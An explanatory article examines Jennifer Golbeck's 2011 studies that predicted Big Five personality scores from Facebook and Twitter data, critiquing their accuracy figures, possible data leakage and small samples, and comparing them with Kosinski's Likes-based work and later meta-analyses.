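# Jennifer Golbeck's 2011 studies predicting personality from Facebook and Twitter

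## What did the two 2011 studies do, and what did they report?

Jennifer Golbeck is a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, College Park, where she wrote her 2005 doctoral thesis on computing trust between members of online social networks. In 2011 she and her colleagues published two papers reporting that software could estimate a person's personality from a social media account, the first using Facebook and the second Twitter.

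Jennifer Golbeck, Cristina Robles and Karen Turner presented their Facebook study, *Predicting Personality with Social Media*, in May 2011 in Vancouver at CHI, the main international conference on human–computer interaction. It ran in alt.chi, a track for unconventional work, and appeared in the conference's extended abstracts, not in its main proceedings. Golbeck, Robles, Michon Edmondson and Turner presented *Predicting Personality from Twitter* later that year at PASSAT/SocialCom, a joint conference of the engineering society IEEE on privacy, security, risk and trust and on social computing.

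### The Big Five and the reason for predicting them

Both papers measure personality with the Big Five. In *Computational Personality Recognition in Social Media*, Farnadi, Sitaraman and colleagues call it the most widely accepted model of personality. It scores each person on five continuous scales rather than sorting people into types. Openness covers curiosity, imagination and a liking for new ideas. Conscientiousness covers being organised, reliable and inclined to plan. Extraversion covers sociability and energy, agreeableness covers cooperation and trust, and neuroticism is a tendency towards anxiety, moodiness and stress. Some researchers score neuroticism in reverse and call it emotional stability.

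In both 2011 studies, Golbeck and colleagues tried to predict people's scores on the Big Five Inventory, a self-report questionnaire. Respondents use a five-point scale to rate how well each of a series of short descriptions fits them, and their score on each trait is the average of their answers for that trait. Golbeck and colleagues describe a 45-question version, but the reference they give for it is not valid. According to the supplement to *The Kernel of Truth in Text-Based Personality Assessment*, a meta-analysis of research on word use and the Big Five, both papers probably used the standard 44-question version.

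The questionnaire measures personality imperfectly. Psychologists check such a test by measuring how well answers to the questions for one trait agree with one another. This measure, Cronbach's alpha, is 1 when they agree perfectly. For the 44-question inventory, the average alphas in the meta-analysis range from 0.77 for agreeableness to 0.87 for extraversion. A model trained on these scores is trained to predict how people describe themselves, including any errors in those descriptions.

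Golbeck's team wanted to estimate people's personality scores without giving them a personality test. Earlier research had linked personality to success at work and in relationships, taste in music, and preferences in interfaces. Some of it suggested that people trust a message more when its manner matches their own personality, so that introverts prefer messages that sound introverted. Websites could make little use of these findings if every visitor had to fill in a questionnaire first. Golbeck and colleagues argued that a site could use scores estimated from profiles to adjust how it presents advertisements, highlight product reviews by people with similar personalities, recommend music, or suggest different friends to introverts and extraverts. They present these uses as opportunities and do not discuss privacy. The US Army Research Laboratory paid for part of the work.

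### The Facebook study: people and data

The team built a Facebook application that gave users the questionnaire and collected all the profile information that Facebook made available to applications. The researchers obtained personality scores for 279 people, along with 161 statistics about their profiles.

The researchers joined each user's status updates, "About Me" text and profile blurb into a single string. These strings averaged 26.6 words, while earlier studies of language and personality had averaged roughly 1,800 to 5,000 words per person. Fifty-four people had written nothing in these fields. The team dropped the 112 people with fewer than ten words, which left 167 with an average of 42.6 words each. The personality scores of those who were dropped and those who stayed did not differ significantly, so the cut probably did not skew the sample's personalities much. But it removed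 two-fifths of the participants, and the results apply to people who write at least a little about themselves.

The remaining users were 31 years old on average. Sixty-eight gave their gender as female, 61 gave it as male, and 38 did not give it. Most (138) lived in the United States, with a few each in India, Australia, Italy and elsewhere.

The models predicted personality from features, meaning measured quantities such as a number of friends or a share of swear words. About half of the features came from Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program that counts how many words fall into set categories. Some categories are grammatical, such as prepositions. Others are psychological or topical, such as words about other people, feelings, seeing and hearing, work, money or food. LIWC produced 81 such statistics for each user. It ignores context, so a word counts the same whether the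 writer is joking, quoting or complaining. In a text of 43 words, one word is more than 2% of the total, so a single mention of pizza can move a person from the bottom of the food category to near the top.

Two features described each user's network: the number of friends and the density, which is the share of possible friendships among those friends that actually exist. Checking every pair of friends took longer than Facebook let an application run, so the team estimated density from a sample of 2,000 pairs per user.

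Much of the rest of a profile was too varied to use directly. Of the 279 original participants, 111 had listed a religion, but in 82 different wordings, and categories with only one or two people each are of little use for statistical prediction. The researchers therefore recorded whether a person had filled in the field at all. For lists of favourite books, films, music and activities, they counted the characters. These measures predicted better than the raw entries. They reflect how much a person chooses to disclose rather than what the person likes. The researchers also took a few features from Facebook's internal records, including the user's ID number, which shows roughly how early someone joined.

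### Which features went with which traits

Before building a predictive model, the team computed the correlation between each feature and each trait. A correlation is a number from -1 to 1 that measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together. A value of 0 means no linear relation, and a negative value means that one quantity tends to fall as the other rises. Golbeck and colleagues describe their results as many weak correlations.

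The largest correlation was 0.264, between conscientiousness and words about social life such as "talk" and "they". More conscientious users also wrote less about seeing things (-0.227) and swore less (-0.171). Extraverts had more friends (0.186), but their networks were less dense (-0.224), which makes sense if they make friends in groups that don't know one another. People with longer lists of favourite books scored somewhat higher on openness (0.158).

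The team also found that users who linked to a personal website averaged 4.01 on openness, compared with 3.71 for those who did not. Women scored higher than men on several traits, but the text and table differ on which ones. The text lists conscientiousness, agreeableness and neuroticism, while the table shows significant differences in conscientiousness, extraversion and neuroticism.

In one result that looks absurd, users with longer last names scored higher on neuroticism. The correlation was 0.184, about as strong as the one between extraversion and number of friends. The researchers suggested, half-seriously, that a lifetime of seeing one's name misspelled might make a person anxious and quick to anger. They added that an unseen factor might explain the correlation, or that it might be statistically significant but false.

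That last possibility deserves more weight than they gave it, and it applies to more than surnames. The final model used 69 features, not counting five that the team constructed later. Comparing each of the 69 with five traits gives 345 correlations. At the usual 5% threshold, about 17 of these would be significant by chance even if no feature were related to personality. In a sample of 167, a correlation reaches significance at roughly 0.15, and the paper's table contains about 20 that do. Some of the links are surely real, but the count alone is little help in telling which.

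*The Kernel of Truth in Text-Based Personality Assessment*, a later meta-analysis, provides more helpful data. It pools 25 samples with about 84,000 people, including the two Golbeck studies. The table compares the strongest word correlations from the Facebook study with the pooled ones, with the sign reversed where the meta-analysis scores emotional stability instead of neuroticism.

| Words about | Trait | Facebook study | Pooled samples |
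|---|---|---|---|
| Social life | Conscientiousness | 0.264 | 0.03 |
| Seeing | Conscientiousness | -0.227 | -0.02 |
| Eating | Neuroticism | 0.207 | 0.02 |
| Feelings in general | Agreeableness | 0.203 | 0.03 |
| Anxiety | Neuroticism | 0.192 | 0.09 |
| Swearing | Conscientiousness | -0.171 | -0.10 |
| Positive emotion | Agreeableness | 0.167 | 0.09 |

Each pooled correlation has the same sign as the original but is smaller, and the four largest correlations in the Facebook study fall nearly to zero. Those that keep about half their size or more are the ones a layperson might have guessed: anxious people use more anxious words, conscientious people swear less, and agreeable people write more cheerfully. The pooled samples include essays, blogs and speech as well as social media, so the type of text may explain part of the difference. The largest correlations in a small sample also tend to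 be overestimates.

### How the Facebook model made its predictions

Weak correlations can together produce a useful prediction if many of them support the same conclusion, and the second half of the study tried to combine them. The researchers first discarded features that could not help, such as the web address of the profile picture and whether the person had posted a status update (everyone had).

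They then constructed five new features, one for each trait. For a given trait they ran a multiple linear regression, a standard method that finds the set of weights with which the existing features best reproduce the known scores. Multiplying each of a user's features by its weight and adding up the products gives a single number:

composite = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

Here x₁ to xₖ are the user's features and w₁ to wₖ are the weights for that trait. Each composite is in effect a first estimate of the personality score. The five composites brought the total to 74 features per user. The paper describes this step before it describes any division of users into training and test groups, and that order matters a good deal in judging how far to trust the accuracy figures.

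The team used two algorithms from Weka, a free collection of machine-learning software, to predict personality scores from the 74 features. M5′Rules produces a list of if–then rules. It grows a decision tree that splits people by their features, such as whether they have more than a certain number of friends, and fits a linear equation to the people at the end of each branch. It keeps the best branch as a rule, sets aside the people that rule covers, and repeats the process on the rest. Gaussian process regression predicts a new person's score from a weighted combination of the scores of people in the training data, giving the most weight to those with the most similar features. When the features carry little information, its predictions tend to stay close to the average.

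The team tested both algorithms with ten-fold cross-validation. In this method, the software divides the users into ten groups, trains a model on nine, predicts the scores of the tenth, and repeats this until each group has been the test group once. The team ran the whole procedure ten times. Cross-validation helps catch a model that has merely memorised its training data, since such a model will do badly on people who weren't in that data.

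Two measures summarise the results. The mean absolute error is the average distance between predicted and actual scores, whatever the direction of the miss:

mean absolute error = (|p₁ − a₁| + |p₂ − a₂| + … + |pₙ − aₙ|) / n

where p is a predicted score, a the actual one, and n the number of people. Golbeck and colleagues converted all scores to a scale from 0 to 1 for this purpose. The other measure is the correlation between predicted and actual scores, which shows whether the model puts people in roughly the right order.

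| Trait | Correlation, M5′Rules | Error, M5′Rules | Correlation, Gaussian process | Error, Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.653 | 0.099 | 0.179 | 0.117 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.595 | 0.104 | 0.094 | 0.117 |
| Extraversion | 0.553 | 0.138 | 0.050 | 0.124 |
| Agreeableness | 0.482 | 0.109 | 0.150 | 0.117 |
| Neuroticism | 0.531 | 0.127 | 0.106 | 0.117 |

The headline claim that the model could predict each trait "to within 11% of the actual values" comes from the error columns. Eleven per cent is an average error, not a limit, so many individual predictions were further off. For extraversion and neuroticism, even the average error under M5′Rules was higher, at nearly 14% and 13%. The percentages are of the length of the scale, not of the person's own score. On the questionnaire's scale from 1 to 5, 11% is about 0.44 of a point, so someone who scored 3.5 would typically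 receive an estimate near 3.1 or 3.9.

The two algorithms have similar errors, with the Gaussian process slightly better on extraversion and neuroticism, but their correlations differ widely. M5′Rules reaches a correlation of about 0.5 or more on every trait, which is at least roughly twice that of the best single feature. The Gaussian process, given the same 74 features, hardly distinguishes high scorers from low ones. On extraversion, its correlation is only 0.050 even though its error is smaller than that of M5′Rules. This can happen because most people score near the middle. The standard deviations of the actual scores, which measure their spread, are between 0.14 and 0.21 on the 0-to-1 scale. A model that predicts close to the average for everyone will therefore seldom miss by much, even if its predictions don't reflect how individuals differ. Whether an error of 11% counts as accurate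 depends on how well such a model would do. The paper's introduction claims large improvements over a baseline, but its results include no baseline figure.

### The Twitter study

The second paper applied the same idea to Twitter, using the same questionnaire and LIWC. Besides the tweets, the team collected public account data, such as numbers of followers and mentions of other users, and counted hashtags and links. They added features from a sentiment analysis, which scores words as positive or negative, and again used Gaussian process regression as a learning algorithm. According to the meta-analysis, the average participant contributed 1,914 words, about 45 times as many as in the Facebook study.

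The Twitter study probably had 50 participants, as a paper that Golbeck published in 2016 implies. A later survey of the field gives 279, which is exactly the number of people who answered the questionnaire for the Facebook study. Golbeck is the better authority on her own sample, and two independent recruitments are unlikely to have both ended at 279. The survey's figure was most likely copied by mistake from the Facebook paper, which is easy to confuse with the Twitter paper because they have nearly the same title, the same year and largely the same team.

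There is similar confusion over where the participants came from. Farnadi and colleagues probably mix up two projects when they attribute Golbeck's Twitter data to myPersonality, a Facebook application through which people took psychological tests and could donate their results to research. A few hundred myPersonality users had posted links to their Twitter accounts, and Quercia, Kosinski and colleagues used those accounts in a Cambridge study from the same year, *Our Twitter Profiles, Our Selves*. Golbeck's Twitter study had only 50 participants, which fits badly with a source of that size.

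Most of the correlations again involved language. According to Vandenhoven and De Clercq's summary in *What Does the Bird Say?*, more conscientious users wrote less about death and sadness, expressed fewer negative emotions, and used "you" more often. Agreeable users also used "you" more often, and wrote less about achievement and money. Linguistic features contributed more to the predictions than any other account features.

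With only 50 people, chance can produce larger correlations than in the Facebook study, and a correlation must reach about 0.28 to count as significant. The meta-analysis's pooled samples also link conscientiousness to fewer negative emotions, with a correlation of -0.10, but the links with death and sadness shrink to -0.03 each. The links with "you" disappear for both traits, and agreeable people write very slightly more about achievement, not less. Vandenhoven and De Clercq did not find the conscientiousness patterns in the tweets of twenty Dutch-speaking Belgians, but that sample is too small to provide much evidence either way.

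The Twitter model's reported errors ranged from 11% to 18%, depending on the trait. Its best result matched the typical Facebook result, and its largest error was clearly larger than the Facebook model's error on any trait. Having much more text did not visibly improve the predictions. One likely reason is that the text came from only 50 people. A model learns how words relate to personality by comparing people, and more tweets from the same 50 describe each person better without adding anyone to compare.

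## How accurate were the predictions?

### Compared with guessing the average

The natural yardstick for the Facebook model's errors is the mean baseline, which predicts the sample's average score for everyone. The standard deviations that Golbeck and colleagues published are enough to estimate how far it would miss. When scores follow a bell curve, their average distance from the mean is about 0.8 standard deviations:

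mean baseline error ≈ standard deviation × √(2/π) ≈ 0.8 × standard deviation

The table applies this to the five traits. The baseline column and the percentages are calculated here and do not appear in the paper.

| Trait | Standard deviation | Mean baseline error | M5′Rules error | Gaussian process error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.15 | 0.120 | 0.099 (17% lower) | 0.117 (2% lower) |
| Conscientiousness | 0.16 | 0.128 | 0.104 (19% lower) | 0.117 (8% lower) |
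| Extraversion | 0.21 | 0.168 | 0.138 (18% lower) | 0.124 (26% lower) |
| Agreeableness | 0.14 | 0.112 | 0.109 (2% lower) | 0.117 (5% higher) |
| Neuroticism | 0.18 | 0.144 | 0.127 (12% lower) | 0.117 (19% lower) |

Across the five traits, M5′Rules missed by about 11.5% of the scale, while guessing the average would miss by about 13%. The difference is less than a tenth of a point on the questionnaire's scale from 1 to 5. For agreeableness, the model may have no advantage. The published standard deviation of 0.14 is rounded and could be anything from 0.135 to 0.145, so guessing the average would give an error between 0.108 and 0.116, a range that includes the model's error of 0.109. If the published errors are sound, the model's gain on the other four traits is real but modest.

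If individual errors follow a bell curve, an average error of 11% means that the estimates for about 42% of people are off by more than that. For about one person in nine, the estimate is off by more than 22% of the scale, or nearly 0.9 of a point. Someone with an ordinary score of 3.5 could then be given a rather extreme one, below 2.7 or above 4.3.

Later researchers have sometimes compared the 11% with figures that measure something else. *A large-scale, in-depth analysis of developers' personalities in the Apache ecosystem* (2019) ranks an average error of about 0.11 as considerably better than the 0.79 that Quercia and colleagues reported for Twitter. But Quercia's team used a 1-to-5 scale, which is four times as long as the 0-to-1 scale, and reported root mean squared error, which gives extra weight to large misses. Converted to an average error on the 0-to-1 scale, again assuming a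 bell curve, 0.79 becomes roughly 0.16, which is still higher than the Facebook figure but much closer to it.

### Errors that do not fit the correlations

For a model whose predictions are sensibly scaled, the error and the correlation are two views of the same thing. If r is the correlation between predicted and actual scores, then for bell-shaped scores

model's error ≈ mean baseline error × √(1 − r²)

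A correlation of 0.5 removes only about 13% of the baseline error, and a correlation of 0.65 about 24%. This explains how M5′Rules could have correlations that psychologists would call strong and still produce errors nearly as large as those of a plain guess. Its correlations imply errors 12% to 24% below the baseline, which roughly agree with the errors in the table, which are 2% to 19% below it.

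The correlations and errors published for the Gaussian process are inconsistent with each other. For extraversion, a correlation of 0.050 should leave the error almost at the baseline of 0.168, but the paper gives 0.124, which would normally require a correlation of about 0.67. For neuroticism, the published error would require a correlation of about 0.58, but the published correlation is 0.106.

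An unusual distribution of scores could lower the baseline somewhat, but probably not by enough. Even if extraversion scores followed a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and long tails, guessing the average would miss by about 0.148. The same column also lists an error of exactly 0.117 for four of the five traits, although the spread of scores on those traits differs by more than a quarter. A model that stays close to the average should make larger errors where people vary more. A mistake in compiling the table would explain both oddities, but this can't be checked from the published figures, so the Gaussian process errors are not a sound basis for any claim about accuracy.

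The same comparison casts doubt on the Twitter result. The Twitter errors ranged from 11% to 18%, while guessing the average would give errors from 11% to 17% in a sample as varied as the Facebook one. Unless the Twitter participants varied much more in personality than the Facebook participants, their tweets added little or nothing to the predictions.

Golbeck's team may have had a baseline for Twitter in its own results. *A Recommender System based on the analysis of personality traits in Telegram social network* (2020) includes a table of earlier research that lists "Zero (R) regression" among the Twitter study's methods. ZeroR is the simplest method in Weka, the software that the team also used for Facebook. When the task is to predict a number, ZeroR ignores every feature and returns the average of the training data, so it is a mean baseline. If the entry is right, the decisive test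 of the Twitter predictions is whether the Gaussian process did better than ZeroR, which cannot be determined from the range of 11% to 18%.

### Possible data leakage

The M5′Rules correlations, from 0.482 to 0.653, are the best evidence that the Facebook model had learned something about individuals. They depend on the five composite features, which the team built using regressions, and the paper does not report whose scores were used in those regressions.

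Cross-validation is a fair test only if the people in the test group had no influence on the model. If the team fitted the five regressions once, using all 167 people, and only then divided the people into ten groups, each person's true scores would have helped set the weights. The composite features would then contain some information about the scores they were used to predict. This is called data leakage, and its effect can be large when there are many features and few people.

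To see how large, imagine that all 69 original features were dice rolls with no connection to personality. A regression would still find weights that reproduce the scores to some extent, because with 69 weights to adjust it can exploit accidental patterns in 167 people. Statisticians measure the fit by R², the share of the variation in the scores that the regression reproduces. For k features of pure noise and n people, its expected value is

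R² = k / (n − 1) = 69 / 166 ≈ 0.42

The correlation between the composite and the true score is the square root of R², or about 0.64. So a composite made from dice rolls would correlate with personality about as strongly as the best predictions in the Facebook study. The figure would be slightly lower if some features largely duplicated others, as word categories often do. An algorithm that relied on this composite would seem to predict personality in cross-validation but would fail on anyone outside the sample. Running the cross-validation ten times would not reveal the fault, because the composite would already contain information about the scores being predicted.

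This calculation, which is not in the paper, shows that the reported correlations would be no evidence of real prediction if the team fitted the regressions on everyone. It does not establish that the team did so. The order of the steps in the paper hints at it, but researchers often describe features before tests regardless of how the software handled them. The team may have refitted the regressions inside each training group of about 150 people and left that detail out of a short paper. In that case there was no leakage of this kind, and the correlations can be taken at face value.

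The gap between the algorithms' results is one reason to think leakage is more than a remote possibility. M5′Rules can build its equations around one strong feature, so it would benefit fully from a leaked composite. A Gaussian process, in its usual form, measures how similar two people are across all 74 features at once, so the other features can obscure a single informative one. Leakage would therefore help M5′Rules much more, and M5′Rules produced the high correlations. But the gap could also arise without leakage, since M5′Rules would also be better at picking out a few features that really were informative.

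The other reason is that correlations this high would be surprising if they were measured on people the model had not been fitted to. No single feature correlated with any trait above 0.264. A regression estimating 69 weights from about 150 people overfits badly, so it would usually predict poorly for new people. To do better, M5′Rules would have had to find strong combinations of weak features in a very small sample.

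Anyone with the original data could quickly check the correlations by fitting the regressions inside each training group and comparing the results. No such re-analysis appears to have been published, and until one is, the correlations are best treated as unconfirmed.

### Weak features and a small sample

The individual correlations add little support. The paper has only about three more significant correlations than chance alone would produce, and that count would typically vary by about four by chance, even if the comparisons were independent. However, some of the correlations, such as the one between extraversion and number of friends, match earlier findings by other researchers.

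According to an earlier draft of the Facebook paper, the team tried several algorithms before choosing two. This is normal practice, but it tends to make the chosen algorithms look more accurate than they are, because each algorithm's result on 167 people is partly luck. Researchers can avoid this by setting aside a group of people, choosing an algorithm without their data, and then testing it on them once. The paper describes no such group. Choosing the algorithms without one could have raised the correlations a little, though it is unlikely to have raised them from near zero to 0.5 or more.

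Even without leakage or selection, the sample was too small to measure the model's accuracy precisely. With 167 people, the usual 95% confidence interval for the extraversion correlation of 0.553 runs from about 0.44 to 0.65. The participants had also chosen to install an application that gave them a personality test, and more than four-fifths lived in the United States. A model that performs well on such a group can do worse on people who write differently or have no interest in personality tests. Cross-validation can't detect this because its test groups come from the same volunteers.

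The Facebook participants also supplied little text, an average of 42.6 words each. Personality Insights, a commercial service that IBM used to offer, rejected any text of fewer than 100 words. Van Mil, Rastogi and Zaidman (2021), in *Promises and Perils of Inferring Personality on GitHub*, also advise against using less than that. When they tested a scoring method based on Golbeck's work, its estimates for most traits kept changing substantially until about 600 words, 14 times the Facebook average. The profile features did not depend on the amount of text, but about half of all the features were word counts.

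### Tests of related models on new people

Van Mil and colleagues ran something close to a test of the Twitter study on different people, which is the best way to answer doubts about a small sample. They collected comments from GitHub, a website where programmers share and discuss code, and invited 2,050 of the commenters to fill in the 44-question Big Five Inventory. The researchers used the true scores from the 267 who did so to check three automatic methods: Personality Insights, a method based on the psychologist Tal Yarkoni's study of blogs, and one based on Golbeck's study of tweets.

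For this last method, van Mil used the significant correlations from the 2011 work as weights instead of running the model that Golbeck's team had trained. He describes the calculation in *Inferring Personality from GitHub Communication Data* (2020), the thesis behind the study. He multiplied the percentage of a person's words in each LIWC category by that category's correlation with a trait, added up the products, and rescaled the totals to run from 0 to 1. This is a crude way to use the findings, because a category that makes up 10% of a text has far more influence on the total than one that makes up 0.1%, even if both have the same correlation with the trait.

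The results were poor. Van Mil and colleagues give an average error rate of 41% for the three methods, but this is not comparable with Golbeck's 11% because it averages the limits within which 95% of the errors fell, while hers is an average error. For bell-shaped errors, an average of 11% corresponds to a 95% limit of about 27%. The limits for the Golbeck-based method were 25% for openness, 31% for agreeableness, 37% for extraversion, 38% for conscientiousness and 68% for neuroticism. In a sample as varied as the Facebook one, guessing the average score for everyone would have limits of 27% to 41%. The method therefore did about as well on four traits as guessing the average probably would have, and much worse on neuroticism. Van Mil and colleagues call the neuroticism scores meaningless and warn against using any of the three methods to make decisions about individuals.

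Part of the failure comes from the change of setting. On GitHub, the code that inserts an image begins with an exclamation mark, which a method based on the tweets would count as a sign of high conscientiousness, high neuroticism and low openness. The researchers removed such code before the main comparison, but programmers discussing software still write differently from people on Twitter. The study shows that the Twitter correlations do not transfer well to programmers' comments when used as simple weights, but not how the original model would have done on new Twitter users.

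Golbeck ran a much larger test of a related tool in *Predicting Personality from Social Media Text* (2016). The tool, Receptiviti, is a commercial service built on LIWC that turns a person's writing into Big Five scores. Golbeck assembled four sets of social media posts from nearly 9,000 people who had also taken a personality test, including the participants in her 2011 studies, and compared Receptiviti's scores with the test scores.

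Receptiviti's average errors were between 15% and 30%, which Golbeck describes as higher than those of other methods in the literature. Its scores correlated weakly with the actual scores, and some of the correlations were negative, meaning that people whom the service rated higher on a trait tended to score slightly lower. This time she included a mean baseline, called "Best Guess", which beat Receptiviti on four of the five traits. The overall range of errors is safer to quote than the figures for single traits, because the averages of some traits in the largest data set appear to have been swapped.

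Golbeck's 2016 paper neither confirms nor refutes the 2011 results. Receptiviti was a different model, trained by other people on other data, and it used only text, while the Facebook model also used friend counts and profile details. Her team also fitted its models to the same groups of people it tested them on, an advantage that a ready-made service lacks. A service can have a large error because its scores are too high or too low for a given group, even if it ranks people correctly. But such a shift doesn't change correlations, so it can't explain the weak and negative ones.

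Golbeck suggested that the scores might still be useful for comparing groups. In a preliminary analysis, differences between groups seemed to remain even though individual scores were far off, and she argued that this might be enough for many applications. Van Mil and colleagues make a similar case for describing teams of programmers. The statistical reasoning is sound if individual errors are random, because they then largely cancel out in an average over a hundred people.

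Averaging over more people does not remove errors that a whole group shares, however. In the GitHub study, the Golbeck-based method had an average error on openness of 13% for people who called themselves fluent in written English and 16% for those who did not. The second group had only 18 people, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, when a method counts words, a difference in language, occupation or topic can look like a difference in personality.

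## How do the studies compare with Kosinski's and later work?

### Three numbers from a Twitter profile

Quercia and colleagues also tried to predict the Big Five from Twitter accounts, in a paper presented at the same conference as Golbeck's Twitter study. They studied more people, 335, but used far less information about each: how many accounts the user followed, how many followers the user had, and how often other people had put the user on a reading list. Twitter showed these counts even for people who kept their tweets private. Quercia's team cited Golbeck's Facebook study as a successful prediction but wrote that nobody had yet studied the personality of Twitter users, so they evidently did not know of her Twitter study.

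Quercia and colleagues used M5′Rules and ran ten-fold cross-validation ten times, as Golbeck's team had done for Facebook. The root mean squared errors ranged from 0.69 for openness to 0.88 for extraversion on a scale from 1 to 5. They called this accurate because the winners of a million-dollar Netflix contest had predicted film ratings, also from 1 to 5, with an error of 0.8567. The comparison is weak because a trait score is an average of several answers, so trait scores bunch closer to the middle than film ratings, which are single whole numbers, and are easier to guess.

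For this kind of error, guessing the average score for everyone gives an error equal to the standard deviation of the scores. Golbeck's Facebook volunteers had standard deviations of 0.56 to 0.84 on the same scale, lower on every trait than the errors of Quercia's model. The two groups took different questionnaires, so this does not prove that guessing the average would have done better than the model. But the strongest correlation between any of the three counts and a trait was -0.19, between followers and neuroticism, and a correlation of that size lowers the error by less than 2% compared with guessing the average.

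### Kosinski and the myPersonality data

MyPersonality, the Facebook application that supplied Quercia's participants, belonged to the psychologist David Stillwell and ran from 2007 to 2012. By 2011 more than five million people had taken its tests. They received their results but no payment, and about 40% agreed to share their scores and profile information with researchers. Golbeck's team started with 279 completed questionnaires, while researchers using myPersonality could start with tens of thousands.

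Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, were the first of these researchers to make a wide range of predictions from Facebook Likes, the pages, films, musicians and brands a user has clicked to endorse. They arranged the Likes of 58,466 Americans in a table with a row for each person and a column for each of 55,814 Likes. A cell was 1 if the person had clicked that Like and 0 if not. Half the people had 68 Likes or fewer, so almost every cell was 0.

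A table like this is too wide and too empty for an ordinary regression. The researchers therefore compressed it with singular value decomposition, a method that finds patterns of Likes that tend to occur together. If people who like one rapper usually like several others, a single number can stand for much of that information. They kept the 100 strongest patterns, called components, and used each person's scores on them in a linear regression:

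predicted trait = α + β₁C₁ + β₂C₂ + … + β₁₀₀C₁₀₀

Here C₁ to C₁₀₀ are the person's component scores, β₁ to β₁₀₀ are the weights, and α is a constant. Ten-fold cross-validation on the 54,373 people with personality scores gave correlations of 0.43 for openness, 0.40 for extraversion and about 0.30 for each of the other three traits.

These correlations are lower than those of the 2011 Facebook study but much more reliable. The compression uses only the Likes, so it cannot leak the personality scores into the predictions. The sample is also too large for chance patterns to matter much. With 100 components and 54,373 people, the formula applied earlier to Golbeck's features gives a correlation of about 0.04 for pure noise, compared with 0.64 for her study.

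Kosinski and colleagues also argued that for openness, Likes were roughly as informative as the personality test itself. When people took the test twice, their openness scores correlated at only 0.50, not far above the model's 0.43. But this is a weak comparison because the test had only 20 questions, four per trait, and a longer one would give more stable scores. For the other traits, the model's correlations were about half as high as the correlations between people's two test scores.

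The same method also predicted traits that people may prefer to keep private. When given one of each, the model could tell a gay man from a heterosexual man 88% of the time and a Democrat from a Republican 85% of the time. It seldom relied on obvious clues. Fewer than 5% of the users labelled as gay had liked an explicitly gay group, and liking "Curly Fries" was one of the best predictors of high intelligence.

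Kosinski's team cited both of Golbeck's papers among earlier work that had predicted personality from profiles and language. Golbeck, Robles and Turner were among the first to predict all five traits from Facebook profile data. François Mairesse and colleagues had already predicted them from writing and conversation. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) calls that early work influential. The large-scale results did not build on Golbeck's data. MyPersonality had been collecting test scores for four years when her papers appeared, and Kosinski's team used different features and a different model.

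### Computers against friends

Two years later, *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015) compared predictions from Likes with friends' judgments. Its 86,220 volunteers had answered a 100-item personality questionnaire, and some of their Facebook friends filled in a questionnaire about them. The computer's predictions correlated at 0.56 with the volunteers' own scores, and the friends' ratings at 0.49.

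The result depended on how many Likes the computer had. According to the University of Cambridge, it needed 10 to beat a work colleague, 70 to beat a friend or flatmate, 150 to beat a parent or sibling, and 300 to beat a spouse. The average user had about 227, enough to beat all of these except the spouse.

The comparison favoured the computer in one respect, because it was trained to reproduce questionnaire scores, whereas friends had to rely on their own idea of the person. If a shy man describes himself as outgoing, a friend who rates him as shy counts as wrong. A later meta-analysis lists correlations between 0.38 and 0.51 for the same study, with an average of 0.43, which is lower than the headline figure. The headline figure may include a correction for measurement error, in which case it isn't directly comparable with uncorrected figures.

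Across the wider literature, people judge personality more accurately than computers do. Hinds and Joinson (2024), in *Digital data and personality*, pooled 30 samples in which people rated others and found average correlations with self-reports from 0.38 for neuroticism to 0.57 for openness. The average for computer predictions, drawn from 42 studies, was 0.30. Hinds and Joinson compared results across different studies, while Youyou's team compared human and computer judgments within one project. Youyou's finding that computers did better therefore probably holds for Facebook users with many Likes, but it is not a general rule.

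### How the 2011 correlations compare with the average

Golbeck's Facebook results can be compared with two meta-analyses of similar studies. Azucar, Marengo and Settanni's *Predicting the Big 5 personality traits from digital footprints on social media* (2018) pooled research on several platforms. Marengo and Montag's *Digital Phenotyping of Big Five Personality Traits via Facebook Data Mining* (2020) updated that work for Facebook alone, using 23 studies, and found an average correlation of 0.34. The table's figures for each trait in the 2018 meta-analysis are as reported in Panfilova and Turdakov's *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* (2024).

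| Trait | Golbeck's Facebook study, 2011 | Likes, 2013 | Pooled, 2018 | Pooled, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Extraversion | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Agreeableness | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Neuroticism | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The 2011 correlations are higher than the pooled ones on every trait. Chance in sampling 167 people does not easily explain the gap, because each pooled correlation falls below the 95% confidence interval of the 2011 one.

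Marengo and Montag included the Facebook study and coded it as cross-validated. They took only the best model from each study, so their average includes the M5′Rules correlations but not the much lower ones from the Gaussian process. They excluded all Twitter studies. Azucar's team excluded papers that reused a data set already in their analysis. Golbeck's Facebook data was one of those sets, so her volunteers can have been counted only once there.

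Only two of the 23 studies report higher correlations than Golbeck's on all five traits. Both had a few hundred participants, and Marengo and Montag coded both as having no cross-validation. Among the cross-validated studies, only Golbeck's reports correlations near 0.5 or above on every trait. One would expect this if the true scores had leaked into the composite features, but it does not prove that they did.

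Golbeck's correlations may also be high because her team combined several kinds of data, including profile details, friend networks and text. Studies that combined kinds of data had correlations about 0.24 higher than studies with only one kind. But this difference depends heavily on the same three small studies with very high correlations. When Farnadi and colleagues combined the same kinds of data for a much larger group, their correlations were only 0.16 to 0.27.

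Marengo and Montag found no significant difference between cross-validated studies and the rest, but their coding makes it hard to conclude that testing a model on its own training data does little harm. The group without cross-validation includes Golbeck's 2016 tests of Receptiviti, which were strict because the service was ready-made. The mostly low correlations from those tests offset the inflated results in the same group.

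Of the 23 studies in the pooled averages, 17 used myPersonality data. The averages therefore show fairly precisely how well software can predict the scores of people who installed that application, but they are less certain for other people. Marengo and Montag concluded that the predictions were too inaccurate for assessing individuals, though they might be useful for groups.

### Language models

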